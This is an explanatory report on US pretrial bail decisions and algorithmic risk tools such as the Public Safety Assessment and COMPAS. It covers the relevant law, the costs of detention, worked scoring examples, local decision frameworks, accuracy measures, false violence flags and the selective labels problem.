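# Algorithmic bail and pretrial risk tools: fairness audits, and whether language models can replace them

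## The pretrial release decision and how risk tools entered it

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the accused person waits for trial at home or in jail. The person has not been convicted, and the case may take months. In *The US Pretrial System*, Dobbie and Yang (2021) estimate that this decision affects roughly 11 million people a year. In many courts the judge sees a score from a pretrial risk tool, a fixed statistical formula that uses facts such as age and past convictions to estimate how likely the person is to miss court or face a new arrest before trial. Researchers, lawyers and legislators disagree about whether these scores are accurate, whether they treat racial groups fairly and whether they change what judges do.

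More recently, researchers have tested whether language models could do the same work. A language model is a general-purpose AI system, like the ones behind ChatGPT, trained on very large amounts of text to continue or answer the text it receives. A user can ask it in ordinary words to predict, recommend or explain, so a court could in principle give it the few facts a risk tool uses, or the whole case file.

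### From booking to the first hearing

After an arrest, officers book the person at the station or jail. They record the name and charge, take fingerprints and a photograph, and search for old convictions and open warrants. Courts in California, Texas and other states use bail schedules, which list bail amounts by type of offense (a top-level felony might carry $50,000). A person who can pay the listed amount can often leave before seeing a judge. In counties with a risk tool, a pretrial services officer usually looks up the person's record and calculates the score around the same time.

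The first court appearance typically comes one to two days after arrest. In New York City it usually comes within 24 hours, according to the Vera Institute of Justice's *Against the Odds*. The accused often appears by video from jail. The judge looks over the charge and criminal history and may ask a few questions. A prosecutor and a defense lawyer can each recommend an outcome, but in some places one or both are absent. Dobbie and Yang report that in many parts of the country the hearing lasts between ten seconds and a few minutes. When people compare a risk tool with a judge's judgment, they may therefore be comparing it with a decision made in very little time.

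The judge has four main options:

- **Release on own recognizance.** The accused promises to come back to court and pays nothing first. A close relative is the unsecured bond, a promise to pay a set sum only if the person fails to return. Wisconsin courts use the name signature bond for release on a promise.
- **Release on conditions.** These range from regular check-ins with a pretrial officer to drug testing, an order to stay away from the alleged victim, an ankle monitor or home confinement.
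- **Cash bail.** The accused must deposit money before leaving jail and gets most of it back after complying. Anyone without the cash can turn to a commercial bail bondsman, who typically keeps a fee of 10% of the bail amount whatever happens.
- **Detention.** The judge refuses release at any price, most often in murder cases.

Cash bail dominated felony cases in 2009, the year of the national figures that Dobbie and Yang use. In the 75 largest counties, 38% of felony defendants paid bail and were released, and 34% stayed in jail because they did not pay. Another 24% were released without a financial condition. Judges refused release outright to only 4%, so most of those jailed before trial could have left if they had paid bail.

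### What the law lets the judge consider

For most of US history, the only lawful purpose of bail was to get the accused back to court. The Eighth Amendment forbids "excessive" bail, and in *Stack v. Boyle* (1951) the Supreme Court held that a judge may not set bail higher than an amount reasonably likely to secure the person's presence at trial. Congress passed the first Bail Reform Act in 1966 so that people, "regardless of their financial status, shall not needlessly be detained" (statute text from Justia).

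Protecting the public became a second aim in the 1970s, as legislatures responded to rising crime. The federal Bail Reform Act of 1984 allows a judge to detain a person when no conditions of release would reasonably assure both the person's appearance and the safety of others. OpenJurist's *18 USC 3142* lists federal judges' options, from personal recognizance to detention, and the factors they must weigh: the nature of the offense, the strength of the evidence, the person's history and characteristics, and the danger that release would pose. The Department of Justice's *Release and Detention Pending Judicial Proceedings*, a manual for federal prosecutors, describes two limits on the power to detain. Conditions need only "reasonably" assure appearance, since nothing can guarantee it, and a federal judge may not set a financial condition that keeps the person in jail. Many state courts lack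 the second limit, which is how a third of felony defendants came to be held in jail on unpaid bail.

The Supreme Court upheld the Bail Reform Act of 1984 in *United States v. Salerno* (1987). Prosecutors had asked to hold Anthony Salerno, whom they described as the head of the Genovese crime family, as dangerous. The Court ruled six to three that such detention is regulation, not punishment, so the government can impose it before a conviction. The majority relied on the Act's safeguards. The Act covers only serious charges, and the government must prove danger by clear and convincing evidence at a hearing where the accused has a lawyer. The Court called detention before trial "the carefully limited exception".

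State courts handle most criminal cases, under state law. Dobbie and Yang counted at least 40 states in 2021 that told judges to consider public safety as well as the risk of flight, while New York was among the few places that considered only flight. Judges have to predict both risks, and a judge who detains someone as dangerous is acting on a crime that has not happened. A risk tool expresses that prediction as a number.

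### What detention costs the accused

The effects of pretrial detention are hard to measure because judges detain the people they consider riskier. If detained people later lose their jobs more often than released people, detention may be the cause, or they may have been worse off to begin with.

*The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, 2018) uses the near-random assignment of bail judges in Philadelphia and Miami to isolate the effect of detention itself. Some judges are much more lenient than others, so two people with the same charge and record can get different release decisions because they saw different judges. For each case, the researchers measured how often the assigned judge released people in other cases, then used those differences in leniency to estimate how detention changed defendants' outcomes. The data cover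 more than 420,000 defendants.

Detention raised the chance of conviction by 14 percentage points. Guilty pleas account for most of that increase. Release lowered the chance of a guilty plea by 10.8 points, according to *Guilty until proven innocent* (2018), a summary by the journal's publisher, the American Economic Association. The likely reason is that a person jailed on a minor charge can often plead guilty, be sentenced to time already served, and go home. Stevenson's *Distortion of Justice* (2018) applied the same method to Philadelphia alone and found a smaller effect in the same direction, 6.2 points.

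In the Philadelphia and Miami data, detention also advanced two of the courts' goals while cases were open. It reduced the likelihood of a missed court date by 15.6 percentage points and of a rearrest by 18.9 points. After their cases ended, however, people who had been detained were 12.1 points more likely to be rearrested, which offset much of the earlier reduction in arrests.

The evidence that detention affects work is weaker than people often imply, and much weaker than the evidence that it affects convictions. In *The Economic Costs of Pretrial Detention*, Dobbie and Yang (2021) estimate that detention lowered the chance of holding a formal job three to four years after the hearing by 9.4 percentage points. The standard error is 5.7 points, so the estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The estimated loss in yearly earnings was $948 with a standard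 error of $1,128, which is compatible with no loss. Their headline figure of $29,000 lost per detained person combines lost wages and benefits and assumes that the yearly loss continues through a whole working life.

All these estimates concern people on whom judges disagree, who make up about 13% of the sample and mostly face misdemeanor or nonviolent charges. They are weak evidence about someone whom every judge would detain. But a score is most likely to change the outcome in cases where judges disagree.

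### From a point scale to statewide tools

Scoring people for pretrial release predates the use of computers to do it. Vera Institute of Justice staff, studying New York's courts, found that in 1960 judges released people on their own recognizance in fewer than 1% of cases. The institute's *A Short History of Vera's Work on the Judicial Process* dates the start of the Manhattan Bail Project to October 1961. Interviewers asked newly arrested people about their jobs, homes and families, then gave points for each tie to the city and subtracted points for a criminal record. The project recommended release without bail for anyone with a local address and at least five points.

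LDF (1969), a civil rights law group then challenging New York's bail system, reported that 98% of a group of 3,500 defendants would return to court without a money bond. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Putting Bail on a Scientific Footing* similarly reports that about 60 people missed trial for reasons within their control. The project had picked these people for their strong ties, so the 98% figure cannot be generalized to everyone arrested. But it did show that judges had been demanding money from many people who would have come back anyway. According to the New York City Criminal Justice Agency, the city's probation officers began rating arrested people for judges across New York in 1964. President Lyndon Johnson credited the project's influence when he signed the 1966 Act.

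Modern tools replaced the hand-picked points with weights that researchers estimate from past cases. These tools spread quickly in the 2010s, helped by the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the foundation now called Arnold Ventures developed and offers for free. The PSA computes three scores from age and criminal history. Kentucky, which already had its own tool, switched to the PSA in 2013, according to Mapping Pretrial Injustice's *National Tools*.

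New Jersey went furthest. In January 2017, its courts began using the PSA statewide and nearly stopped setting cash bail, while judges gained the power to detain dangerous defendants outright. California passed a law in 2018 to abolish cash bail and sort people by risk, but the bail industry forced a referendum, and about 56% of voters rejected the law in November 2020. Some civil rights groups had also opposed it because their distrust of the algorithms outweighed their dislike of bail bondsmen. Many California counties kept using risk tools after the vote, and California Courts' *Pretrial Release* includes validation studies of four of these tools.

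In September 2023, Illinois became the first state to end cash bail completely. Its judges may consult a risk tool but may not detain anyone on a score alone. The Coalition to End Money Bond's *It's Been Three Years Since the Pretrial Fairness Act Went Into Effect* (2026) reports fewer people in jail before trial and more time spent on each case. Tabor and Kapoor's *Three things to know three years later* (2026), written for a think tank critical of the law, reports that new charges rose in Cook County while crime was falling nationally. Both sources are advocates, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the law's effect from other changes in Chicago.

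Since then, political action has mostly favored detention. In August 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Attorney General to list places that had largely ended cash bail, with the aim of cutting their federal funds. That November, Texas voters approved an amendment requiring judges to deny bail in some violent felony cases. In July 2026 the National Police Association (2026) endorsed a federal bill, the Cashless Bail Reporting Act. Voters approved four more state measures in 2026 that widened courts' power to deny or restrict bail (Contreras, 2026, *The blue wave's tough-on-crime surprise*). Indiana's passed with 59% of the vote (News Now Warsaw, 2026, *Election update*), and Tennessee's passed "overwhelmingly" (McGee, 2026, *Tennesseans change bail rules for several crimes with passage of Amendment 1*). There are exceptions, such as a ruling that kept in place the Houston area's release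 policy for minor charges (Nguyen, 2026, *Harris County’s cashless bail policy for misdemeanors upheld*).

These measures give judges more occasions to predict whether a defendant is dangerous, with or without a tool. The R Street Institute's *10 Practical Ways to Improve State Bail Systems*, published in October 2026, urges states to require a validated risk tool at the earliest bail decision, but never to make it the sole basis for detention.

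Nobody keeps an official national register of tools. The broadest count comes from a database that covers more than 1,000 counties in 46 states and the District of Columbia, according to The Appeal's *New Data Suggests Risk Assessment Tools Have Little Impact on Pretrial Incarceration*. Its compilers were still questioning counties in 2019. Mapping Pretrial Injustice's *Where are Risk Assessments Being Used* adds that 11 entire states and 178 further counties used one of a handful of common national tools. Other counts are much lower. Dobbie and Yang wrote in 2021 that more than 39 jurisdictions had adopted risk tools such as the PSA, and Good Morning America reported more than 50 for the PSA alone. These figures are hard to compare with the county counts because a "jurisdiction" can be one county or all of New Jersey. The database's compilers also interviewed pretrial agencies and found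 that few were checking whether their tool worked as intended.

### Base rates, thresholds and two kinds of error

Checking a tool starts with the base rate, the share of people in a group who experience the predicted event. Among felony defendants released in the 75 largest counties in 2009, 17% missed a court date and 16% had a new arrest within a year. Only 3% were still missing after a year, so most defendants recorded as a "failure to appear" had not fled.

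A base rate applies to a particular group, event and period. The National Police Association supports its case with a claim about people whom courts free without bail despite a recent arrest for a violent felony: more than half of them, it says, have a new arrest in the next two years. Even if that is right, it does not conflict with the 16%, because it describes a much narrower group over a period twice as long.

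A tool produces a range of scores, and someone has to choose a threshold, the score at which "high risk" begins. The table shows an invented group of 100 people released before trial. Seventeen missed court, as in the 2009 figures, and the threshold classifies 30 people as high risk.

| | Missed court | Attended every date | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled high risk | 10 | 20 (false positives) | 30 |
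| Labeled low risk | 7 (false negatives) | 63 | 70 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

A false positive is a person labeled high-risk who would have attended court and avoided a new arrest if released. A false negative is a person labeled low-risk who misses court or is arrested again. This imaginary tool does find real differences, since a third of the high-risk group missed court compared with a tenth of the low-risk group. Yet two-thirds of the people labeled high-risk attended every date. This is common when the base rate is low, because mislabeling even a small share of the many people who would attend can produce more false positives than correct high-risk labels.

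Moving the threshold reduces one type of error and increases the other. If only the ten highest scores counted as high risk, and four of those ten people missed court, there would be 6 false positives and 13 false negatives. If the label covered the top 50, and 13 of them missed court, there would be 37 false positives and 4 false negatives. Statistics alone can't determine which threshold is better, because that depends on how many people a court is willing to jail needlessly to prevent one missed date or one new crime. Anyone who chooses a threshold makes that judgment, whether or not they discuss it.

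## How a risk tool turns a criminal record into a recommendation

To use the PSA, court staff answer nine questions about a defendant's age, charge and record. Software assigns points to the answers, totals them and converts the totals to scores. A table, known as a decision framework or a release conditions matrix, then matches the scores to a recommendation for the judge. The points are the same everywhere, but each county or state writes its own table.

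### Nine inputs and three totals

The points below come from the official scoring sheet, *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), which the national project Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research publishes for courts that use the tool. Each column lists the points used to predict a different outcome, and a dash means that the fact does not count toward that prediction.

| Fact about the defendant | Missed court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
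|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Current charge is violent and defendant is 20 or younger | – | – | 1 more |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Any prior conviction | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior violent convictions | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
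| Missed court in the past two years | 2 for once, 4 for more | 1 for once, 2 for more | – |
| Missed court before that | 1 | – | – |
| Past sentence to jail or prison | – | 2 | – |
| Maximum | 7 | 13 | 7 |

Staff take the answers from official records. Under Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), they may not use juvenile records or anything the defendant tells them, and a past jail sentence counts only if it was for at least 14 days. The assessment does not use race, ethnicity or geography, according to the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016).

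The software converts the first two totals to scores from 1 to 6. The "violence flag" is yes if the total in the last column is four or more, and no otherwise. The table below also shows the share of people at each score who later missed court or were arrested in the data used to build the tool. These figures come from a Stanford Law School (2019) factsheet on the PSA.

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
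|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed-court points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7 |
| Share who missed court | 10% | 15% | 20% | 31% | 35% | 40% |
| New-arrest points | 0 | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7–8 | 9–13 |
| Share with a new arrest | 10% | 15% | 23% | 30% | 48% | 55% |

### Scoring one defendant

Suppose police arrest Daniel, who is 22, for felony theft. He missed one hearing in a misdemeanor shoplifting case before pleading guilty at 18 and getting probation. A misdemeanor drug charge from last year is still pending, and he missed a hearing in that case eight months ago. The court issued a warrant for each missed hearing.

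For missed court, Daniel gets 1 point for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction, 2 for the recent missed hearing and 1 for the old one. The total is 5, which converts to a score of 5. For new arrest, he gets 2 points for his age, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the misdemeanor conviction and 1 for the recent missed hearing. The total is 7, which also converts to a score of 5. For violence, he gets 1 point for the pending charge and 1 for the conviction. The total is 2, which is too low for a flag.

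If the police had arrested Daniel just after his 23rd birthday, he would not have received the two points for age, and his new-arrest score would have fallen to 4. The tool uses age at arrest, even if the alleged offense happened earlier, so a slow investigation can lower a score.

The pending charge matters more. Without it, Daniel would score 4 for missed court and 3 for new arrest. He would have these lower scores if a prosecutor had dropped the charge, or if he had pleaded guilty to it a week before the theft arrest and received probation again. The guilty plea would lower his scores because the charge would no longer be pending and a second misdemeanor conviction adds no points.

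Multnomah County, Oregon, explains in its validation report that the PSA describes patterns among groups of people released earlier and places a new defendant in one of those groups. None of these numbers is therefore Daniel's own probability of failing.

### From scores to advice

Frameworks from four places show what Daniel's scores would mean in practice: the matrix from Tuolumne County, California (2024); Boone County Adult Court Services' *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix (RCM)*; New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024); and the City of New Orleans' undated *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*. The first number in each heading is the missed-court score.

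| | Daniel at 22 (5 and 5) | Daniel at 23 (5 and 4) | At 22, no pending charge (4 and 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuolumne County | Release, monthly check-ins | Release, monthly check-ins | Release, no check-ins |
| Boone County | Release, weekly check-ins | Release, weekly check-ins | Release, check-ins twice a month |
| New Jersey | Release with home detention or electronic monitoring, plus calls and meetings every two weeks | Release, calls and meetings every two weeks | Release, one call a month |
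| New Orleans | Detention hearing | Release, two meetings and two calls a month | Release, one meeting and one call a month |

With the same record, Daniel would be recommended for a detention hearing in New Orleans and a monthly check-in in Tuolumne County. His birthday would change the New Orleans recommendation to release but would not affect the recommendations in Tuolumne or Boone County.

This gap exists partly because the tables serve different purposes. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* advises counties to leave detention out, because the law determines who is eligible for it, and to use the matrix only after a judge has decided on release. Boone County's matrix follows that model, so it assigns release with weekly check-ins even to a defendant who scores 6 on both scales. In New Jersey, a 6 on either scale normally leads to "No Release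 Recommended". But the Tuolumne and Boone matrices also set different levels of supervision for the same person, and neither contains a statistical mistake. The guide leaves the content of every box to a local team, usually including judges, prosecutors, defense lawyers, police and jail staff, who must decide how much supervision a given risk justifies and how much the county can afford.

Counties also start using a tool without knowing the local success rate for each score. Tuolumne's matrix uses rates from the places where researchers developed and tested the PSA, and lists people with a new-arrest score of 5 as 55% likely to avoid arrest. Boone County, which reports that it has validated the tool locally, lists 74% for the same score.

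Some rules override the risk scores because the charge is serious. New Jersey changed its framework in August 2022 after the legislature passed a law on gun cases, as the state's courts director explained in a memo to judges (Grant (2022), in *Criminal Justice Reform*). The current version recommends against release for anyone charged with possessing a machine gun, for example, even if both scores are 1.

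A 20-year-old with no convictions who is charged with assault while another charge is pending gets four points and a violence flag. In New Jersey, a flag combined with a violent charge leads to a recommendation against release whenever the law allows detention. Yet most flags are false positives. The flag covers the top three of six violence bands, and in the original data only 4.3%, 6.1% and 11.1% of people in those bands had a new violent arrest.

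All these frameworks assume, on thin evidence, that people with higher scores need closer supervision. According to the guide, two studies found that monitoring improved court attendance most among people at moderate or higher risk, but research has not shown that it reduces arrests in any way a judge could use. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) identifies the underlying problem, which is that a risk score estimates what will happen if the court does nothing. It therefore cannot distinguish a person whom bail or monitoring would keep out of trouble from one for whom it would change nothing or make things worse.

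### How researchers set the points

The PSA's developers began with 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions, dated 2001 to 2011. About half were usable, all involving people released at some point before trial. The developers considered hundreds of facts and kept the nine that best predicted the outcomes across jurisdictions. They found that facts requiring an interview, such as employment, did not improve the predictions.

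The developers set the points using logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how several facts together change the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. It gives each fact an odds ratio. A fact with an odds ratio of 2 doubles the odds, so a person with a 20% chance of missing court (odds of 1 to 4) would move to 33% (odds of 2 to 4). Rounding the odds ratios loses some precision, but Christopher Lowenkamp, one of the developers, told Stanford Law School that they did it to make scoring easier and to help the tool work in new places.

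The developers of New York City's tool published their regression results, so readers can see how they converted each factor into points. *Updating the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Release Assessment* (Luminosity and the University of Chicago's Crime Lab New York, 2020) reports that two research teams tested about 2,000 ways of describing a defendant's record and community ties, and settled on eight factors. Each factor has a coefficient, which measures how strongly it predicts the outcome. A warrant for missing court in the past year had a coefficient of 0.738 and became 6 points. A warrant two to five years old had a coefficient of 0.395 and became 3 points. Having no phone also became 3 points, although its coefficient was higher, at 0.455.

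The teams grouped counts into categories because the first event is usually the most informative. Among released people, 11.3% of those with no warrants in the past five years missed court, compared with 23.2% of those with one warrant and 27.6% of those with two. The PSA groups counts in a similar way, with categories for "once" and "more than once."

The New York teams considered machine learning, in which a computer searches for complicated patterns that nobody specified in advance. They rejected methods such as the random forest, which combines many decision trees, because they wanted judges and lawyers to see how a score was calculated and correct a wrong entry during the hearing. Most places have made the same choice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on courts' use of prediction and found only one advanced machine-learning tool in use, at Pennsylvania's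 parole board. They found mixed evidence that such methods predict crime better than older ones. Machine learning gains most from rich data such as images or text, but a risk tool typically has only a handful of facts about age and record.

### COMPAS and a tool built for one city

COMPAS is a commercial package of scales from Northpointe, now called Equivant. A separate Stanford Law School factsheet (2019) describes the formula for the package's pretrial scale, which is of the same general type as the PSA's and adds eight weighted items to a constant. Five items concern the current charge, pending cases, past jail sentences, missed hearings and arrests while on release. The other three are drug history, employment and time in the current neighborhood. The company developed the scale from data on 2,831 felony defendants in one Michigan county.

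The items and the form of the equation are public, but the company makes the weights available only to licensed users and "stakeholders". A defendant could therefore learn that unemployment counts, but not how much it raised the score. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, researchers who have tried to reconstruct COMPAS from the outside have found something close to a weighted sum. For California, the company designed a replacement that is a plain checklist of seven unweighted items.

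COMPAS also differs in that its scores, from 1 to 10, rank a person within a comparison group called the norm group, according to Northpointe's (2011) guide for practitioners. A score of 8 means that the person ranks above roughly 70% of that group, not that they have an 80% chance of failing. If the norm group consists mostly of highly violent people, a low score does not necessarily mean a low risk of violence. The pretrial scale also treats a missed court date and a new felony arrest as one outcome, so a judge can't tell from the score which one it predicts. The distinction matters because a text reminder might prevent a missed date but would do little to prevent a felony.

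New York City's tool predicts only whether a person will attend every court date. Each defendant starts with 25 points and loses some for each risk factor. The New York City Criminal Justice Agency's *Guide to Pretrial Release Assessment* (2026) lists all the deductions. Daniel would lose 6 points for his recent warrant, 2 for having two warrants in five years, and 3 for the pending charge. His age would not affect his score. If he has a phone and a settled address, he would end with 14 points. The guide estimates that 62 of every 100 people with that score attend every court date.

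If Daniel had no phone and no address, he would lose another 8 points and fall into a group in which an estimated 33 of 100 people attend every court date. His PSA results would not change. The New York developers included these facts because they helped predict attendance, since a court cannot easily remind someone it cannot reach. But including them also means that homelessness lowers a person's score almost as much as a recent warrant does. The New York City Criminal Justice Agency updated the attendance estimates in March 2026 (*Updating the Data*, 2026), but the points are still those from 2020.

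### What the three outcomes leave out

The PSA's scoring manual defines a **failure to appear** as missing at least one hearing before the case ends, if the court responds with a warrant, a summons or something similar. This definition treats a person who fled the same as one who forgot the date or had no ride. Staff must count past hearings that a person missed while in the hospital, and those for which there is no proof that the summons arrived. They may tell the judge about the circumstances, but they can't remove the points.

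The counting rules can change the recommendation. If a person misses one morning in court with hearings in two cases, staff count two failures. If Daniel's recent absence had also covered a hearing in a second case that has since been dismissed, his missed-court total would be 7 instead of 5, and his score would rise to 6. In New Jersey, the recommendation would then change from monitored release to no release.

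Most people who miss court have not fled, according to the 2009 national figures. Reminders by letter, phone or text can prevent many absences. The guide to the release conditions matrix, summarizing several studies, reports that they improve appearance rates by about 30% to 50%. This probably means a reduction in missed dates, since 83% of people already attended in 2009 and a 30% increase would take that rate above 100%. A reduction of that size would leave about 9% to 12% of people missing court, down from 17%. If a text message can prevent that many absences, a high missed-court score is often a reason to send one and only sometimes a reason to consider jail.

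A **new criminal arrest** is any arrest, citation or summons during release for an offense that could carry jail time. It counts whether or not a conviction follows, and shoplifting counts the same as murder. Crimes that never lead to an arrest do not count. The measure therefore depends on where police patrol and whom they stop, as well as on what people do, which is one source of the dispute about race.

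A **new violent criminal arrest** is narrower, but it depends on each jurisdiction's own list of violent offenses. It is also a poor guide to the worst outcomes. Boone County warns that the PSA is not designed to predict whether domestic violence will turn deadly, which is often what the judge most wants to know.

### Errors and gaps in the record

A risk score depends on the quality of the criminal record behind it, and records from other states are a common weak point. PSA staff must check them, but many entries are unclear. If staff cannot tell whether an out-of-state charge is still pending, they leave it out. If they cannot find out whether a conviction was for a violent offense, they do not count it as violent. These rules favor the defendant when the record is unclear, but they underrate some people with serious records in other states. New York City's tool excludes all criminal history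 from outside New York State.

By contrast, Colorado's first statewide tool, the Pretrial Justice Institute's *Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool (v1)* (2013), gave an unknown answer the same points as the riskier answer on questions about a phone, home ownership, housing payments, alcohol problems and mental health treatment. A person who answered none of the five would get 26 of a possible 82 points, before any points for a criminal record.

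The PSA also uses the charge at booking, which can be wrong and which a prosecutor may later reduce. If a violent charge becomes a nonviolent one, staff are supposed to rescore the defendant, but the judge may already have acted on the original flag.

The tool's terms of use provide some protection against mistakes. They forbid staff to add up the points by hand and require every report to list the nine answers beside the scores (Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, 2022). A defense lawyer can then spot a conviction that belongs to someone else, but only if the lawyer sees the report in time. In the four Utah counties where Imai and colleagues ran a trial of the PSA, judges made the first release decision from electronic files, with no hearing and no statement from the defense. Utah's software also could not score people whose out-of-state records it couldn't read, so judges decided those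 cases without the tool.

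## How accuracy is measured when detained people have no outcome

Researchers check a risk tool by comparing its scores with what defendants did after release. They have no such record for people who stayed in jail, because jail staff bring them to court. Most published accuracy figures therefore describe only the defendants who were released.

### AUC and calibration

The simplest measure of accuracy is the share of correct predictions, but it is misleading when failures are rare. If 5% of released defendants have a new arrest, a tool that predicts "no arrest" for everyone is right 95% of the time, even though it doesn't help a judge distinguish between defendants. Validation studies usually report the AUC ("area under the curve") instead, which is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who fails than to a randomly chosen person who does not. Guessing gives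 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose a tool scores five released defendants. The two who missed court had scores of 5 and 3, and the three who attended had scores of 4, 2 and 1. Pairing each person who missed court with each person who attended gives six pairs. The person who missed court has the higher score in five of them, all except the pair with scores of 3 and 4, so the AUC is five divided by six, or about 0.83. A tied pair would count as half.

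Real tools do less well. *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. Newer methods do not necessarily exceed this range. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) combined two machine-learning methods with detailed court records and reached an AUC of 0.69.

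An AUC of 0.7 means that the tool ranks 7 pairs in 10 correctly, but a judge sees one defendant at a time, and AUC doesn't measure how often a high-risk label is right. In the invented group from the earlier table, 17 of 100 people missed court. The tool's AUC for that group is 0.67, near the middle of the published range, yet two-thirds of its high-risk labels were wrong.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every predicted risk were twice as high as it should be, the AUC would not change, but a judge would read "40%" for a defendant whose risk was 20%. Checking calibration would reveal this error. A tool is well calibrated if about 20 of every 100 people with a predicted risk of 20% go on to fail, and likewise at other levels. Calibration is not enough by itself, because a tool that gave everyone in the invented group a 17% risk would be perfectly calibrated but have an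 AUC of 0.5.

Calibration can also fail when a tool is used in a new place. For example, the PSA might rank defendants equally well in Tuolumne and Boone counties, but the success rates that Tuolumne County took from elsewhere could be far from its actual rates.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies report calibration. One likely reason is that most tools produce points or categories, so there is no predicted percentage to check until someone assigns one to each score or category. The AUC also lets researchers compare tools that use different scales.

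### Why most violence flags are wrong

Neither measure shows what share of "high risk" labels are right, and for violence that share is usually low. If 50 of 1,000 released defendants (5%) will have a new arrest for a violent crime, and a tool flags 40% of those 50 and 10% of everyone else, it makes 20 correct flags and 95 false positives. The flag is then right for 20 of 115 people, or about 17%.

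The tool in this example is four times as likely to flag a person who will have a violent arrest as a person who will not. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds of a violent arrest before the flag by this ratio gives the odds that the flag is right. Here the odds rise from 1 to 19 to 4 to 19, which is again a probability of 17%.

Pollanen (2026) used this rule in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* to work out how strong a tool would have to be at different base rates.

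| Share with a new violent arrest | Flags that are right, with a likelihood ratio of 4 | Likelihood ratio needed for half the flags to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 19 |
| 3% | 11% | 32 |
| 2% | 8% | 49 |
| 1% | 4% | 99 |

The rate of violent felony arrest before trial is typically 2% to 5%, and Pollanen puts the likelihood ratios of current tools at about 2 to 6. In Broward County, Florida, COMPAS labeled as high risk 39.6% of people who had a new violent arrest and 9.2% of those who did not, a likelihood ratio of 4.3. Of the people labeled high risk, 47% had a new violent arrest, but the rate for everyone in the dataset was 17.3%, partly because it used a broader definition of violence. If the overall rate were 3%, the same likelihood ratio would put the rate among people labeled high risk at 12%.

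Adjusting the percentages afterward (recalibration) does not help. It can correct an overstated 50% to 12%, but it keeps people in the same order, so the same people stay above any given cutoff in that order.

The arithmetic is correct, but the evidence for the range of 2 to 6 is limited. The range comes from one Florida dataset and from published AUCs, which do not determine the likelihood ratio at a particular threshold. Still, the PSA's development data support a similar conclusion, since even a flag limited to the highest violence band would have been wrong about eight times in nine. A much stricter cutoff might be wrong less often, but it would flag very few people and miss most of those who go on to be violent.

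The 50% benchmark is more open to dispute. Bail law generally does not state the required danger as a percentage, and Pollanen offers 50% only as an analogy with "more likely than not". Federal judges in one survey put the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence" at about 75%. But a standard of proof describes how sure a court must be of its finding, and a court can be very sure that someone poses a 20% risk. Whether a 20% risk justifies jail is a value judgment, like any choice of threshold. With a base rate of 3% and a likelihood ratio of 4, a flagged person has about an 11% risk of committing a violent offense, so a court would have to jail about nine flagged people to prevent one offense, even if jail always prevented it. The same risk might still justify regular check-ins.

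Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021) defend risk tools in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*. They accept that typically less than 1% to 3% of released people are arrested for violence before trial, but argue that tools still predict it much better than chance and should be compared with judges' unaided judgment, which they consider worse. This is compatible with Pollanen's result. In a group with a 3% base rate, a flagged person with an 11% risk is almost four times as risky as the average person, but will still probably not be violent. Judges face the same base rates, so Pollanen's limit also applies to them. It is therefore a stronger argument against jailing people on anyone's prediction of violence than against using a tool to make the prediction.

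Another objection is that these base rates come from released defendants, while the people in jail may be more dangerous. Pollanen replies that doubling the base rate from 3% to 6% would only lower the required ratio from 32 to about 16. Pollanen also says a higher true base rate would make the analysis more conservative, but this is backward, since a higher rate would make accurate flags easier to achieve. The conclusion still holds because a ratio of 4.3 is far below even 16. At 4.3, half the flags would be right only if about 19% of defendants would have a violent arrest, more than six times the 3% figure. That is implausible for defendants as a whole, but it could be true of a small group whom every judge detains, and data on released people cannot rule it out.

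### The missing outcomes

This gap in the data also affects predictions of missed court dates and ordinary arrests. Computer scientists call it the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses bail as an example. The outcome exists only if a judge releases the defendant, so the people with known outcomes are not a random sample.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. Judges release 70 of them, and 14 of the 70 miss court. What share of all 100 would have missed court if released? In symbols, let *X* be the recorded facts, *D* be 1 for release and 0 for detention, and *Y* be 1 if the person would miss court when released. Then:

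P(*Y*=1 | *X*) = P(*D*=1 | *X*) × P(*Y*=1 | *D*=1, *X*) + P(*D*=0 | *X*) × P(*Y*=1 | *D*=0, *X*)

The court's data supply three of the four quantities on the right. The release rate is 70%, the detention rate is 30%, and 20% of released people missed court. The fourth, the share of detained people who would have missed court if released, is unknown. The overall rate could therefore be anywhere from 14%, if none of them would have missed court, to 44%, if all of them would have.

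The simplest assumption, that the 30 would have behaved like the 70 with the same records, could be wrong because the judge may have noticed something missing from the data, such as a relative's offer to drive the defendant to court or a remark about leaving the state. If judges used such facts well, the detained people were riskier than their records suggest, but if judges reacted to a defendant's manner or clothing, the two groups may have been about equally risky.

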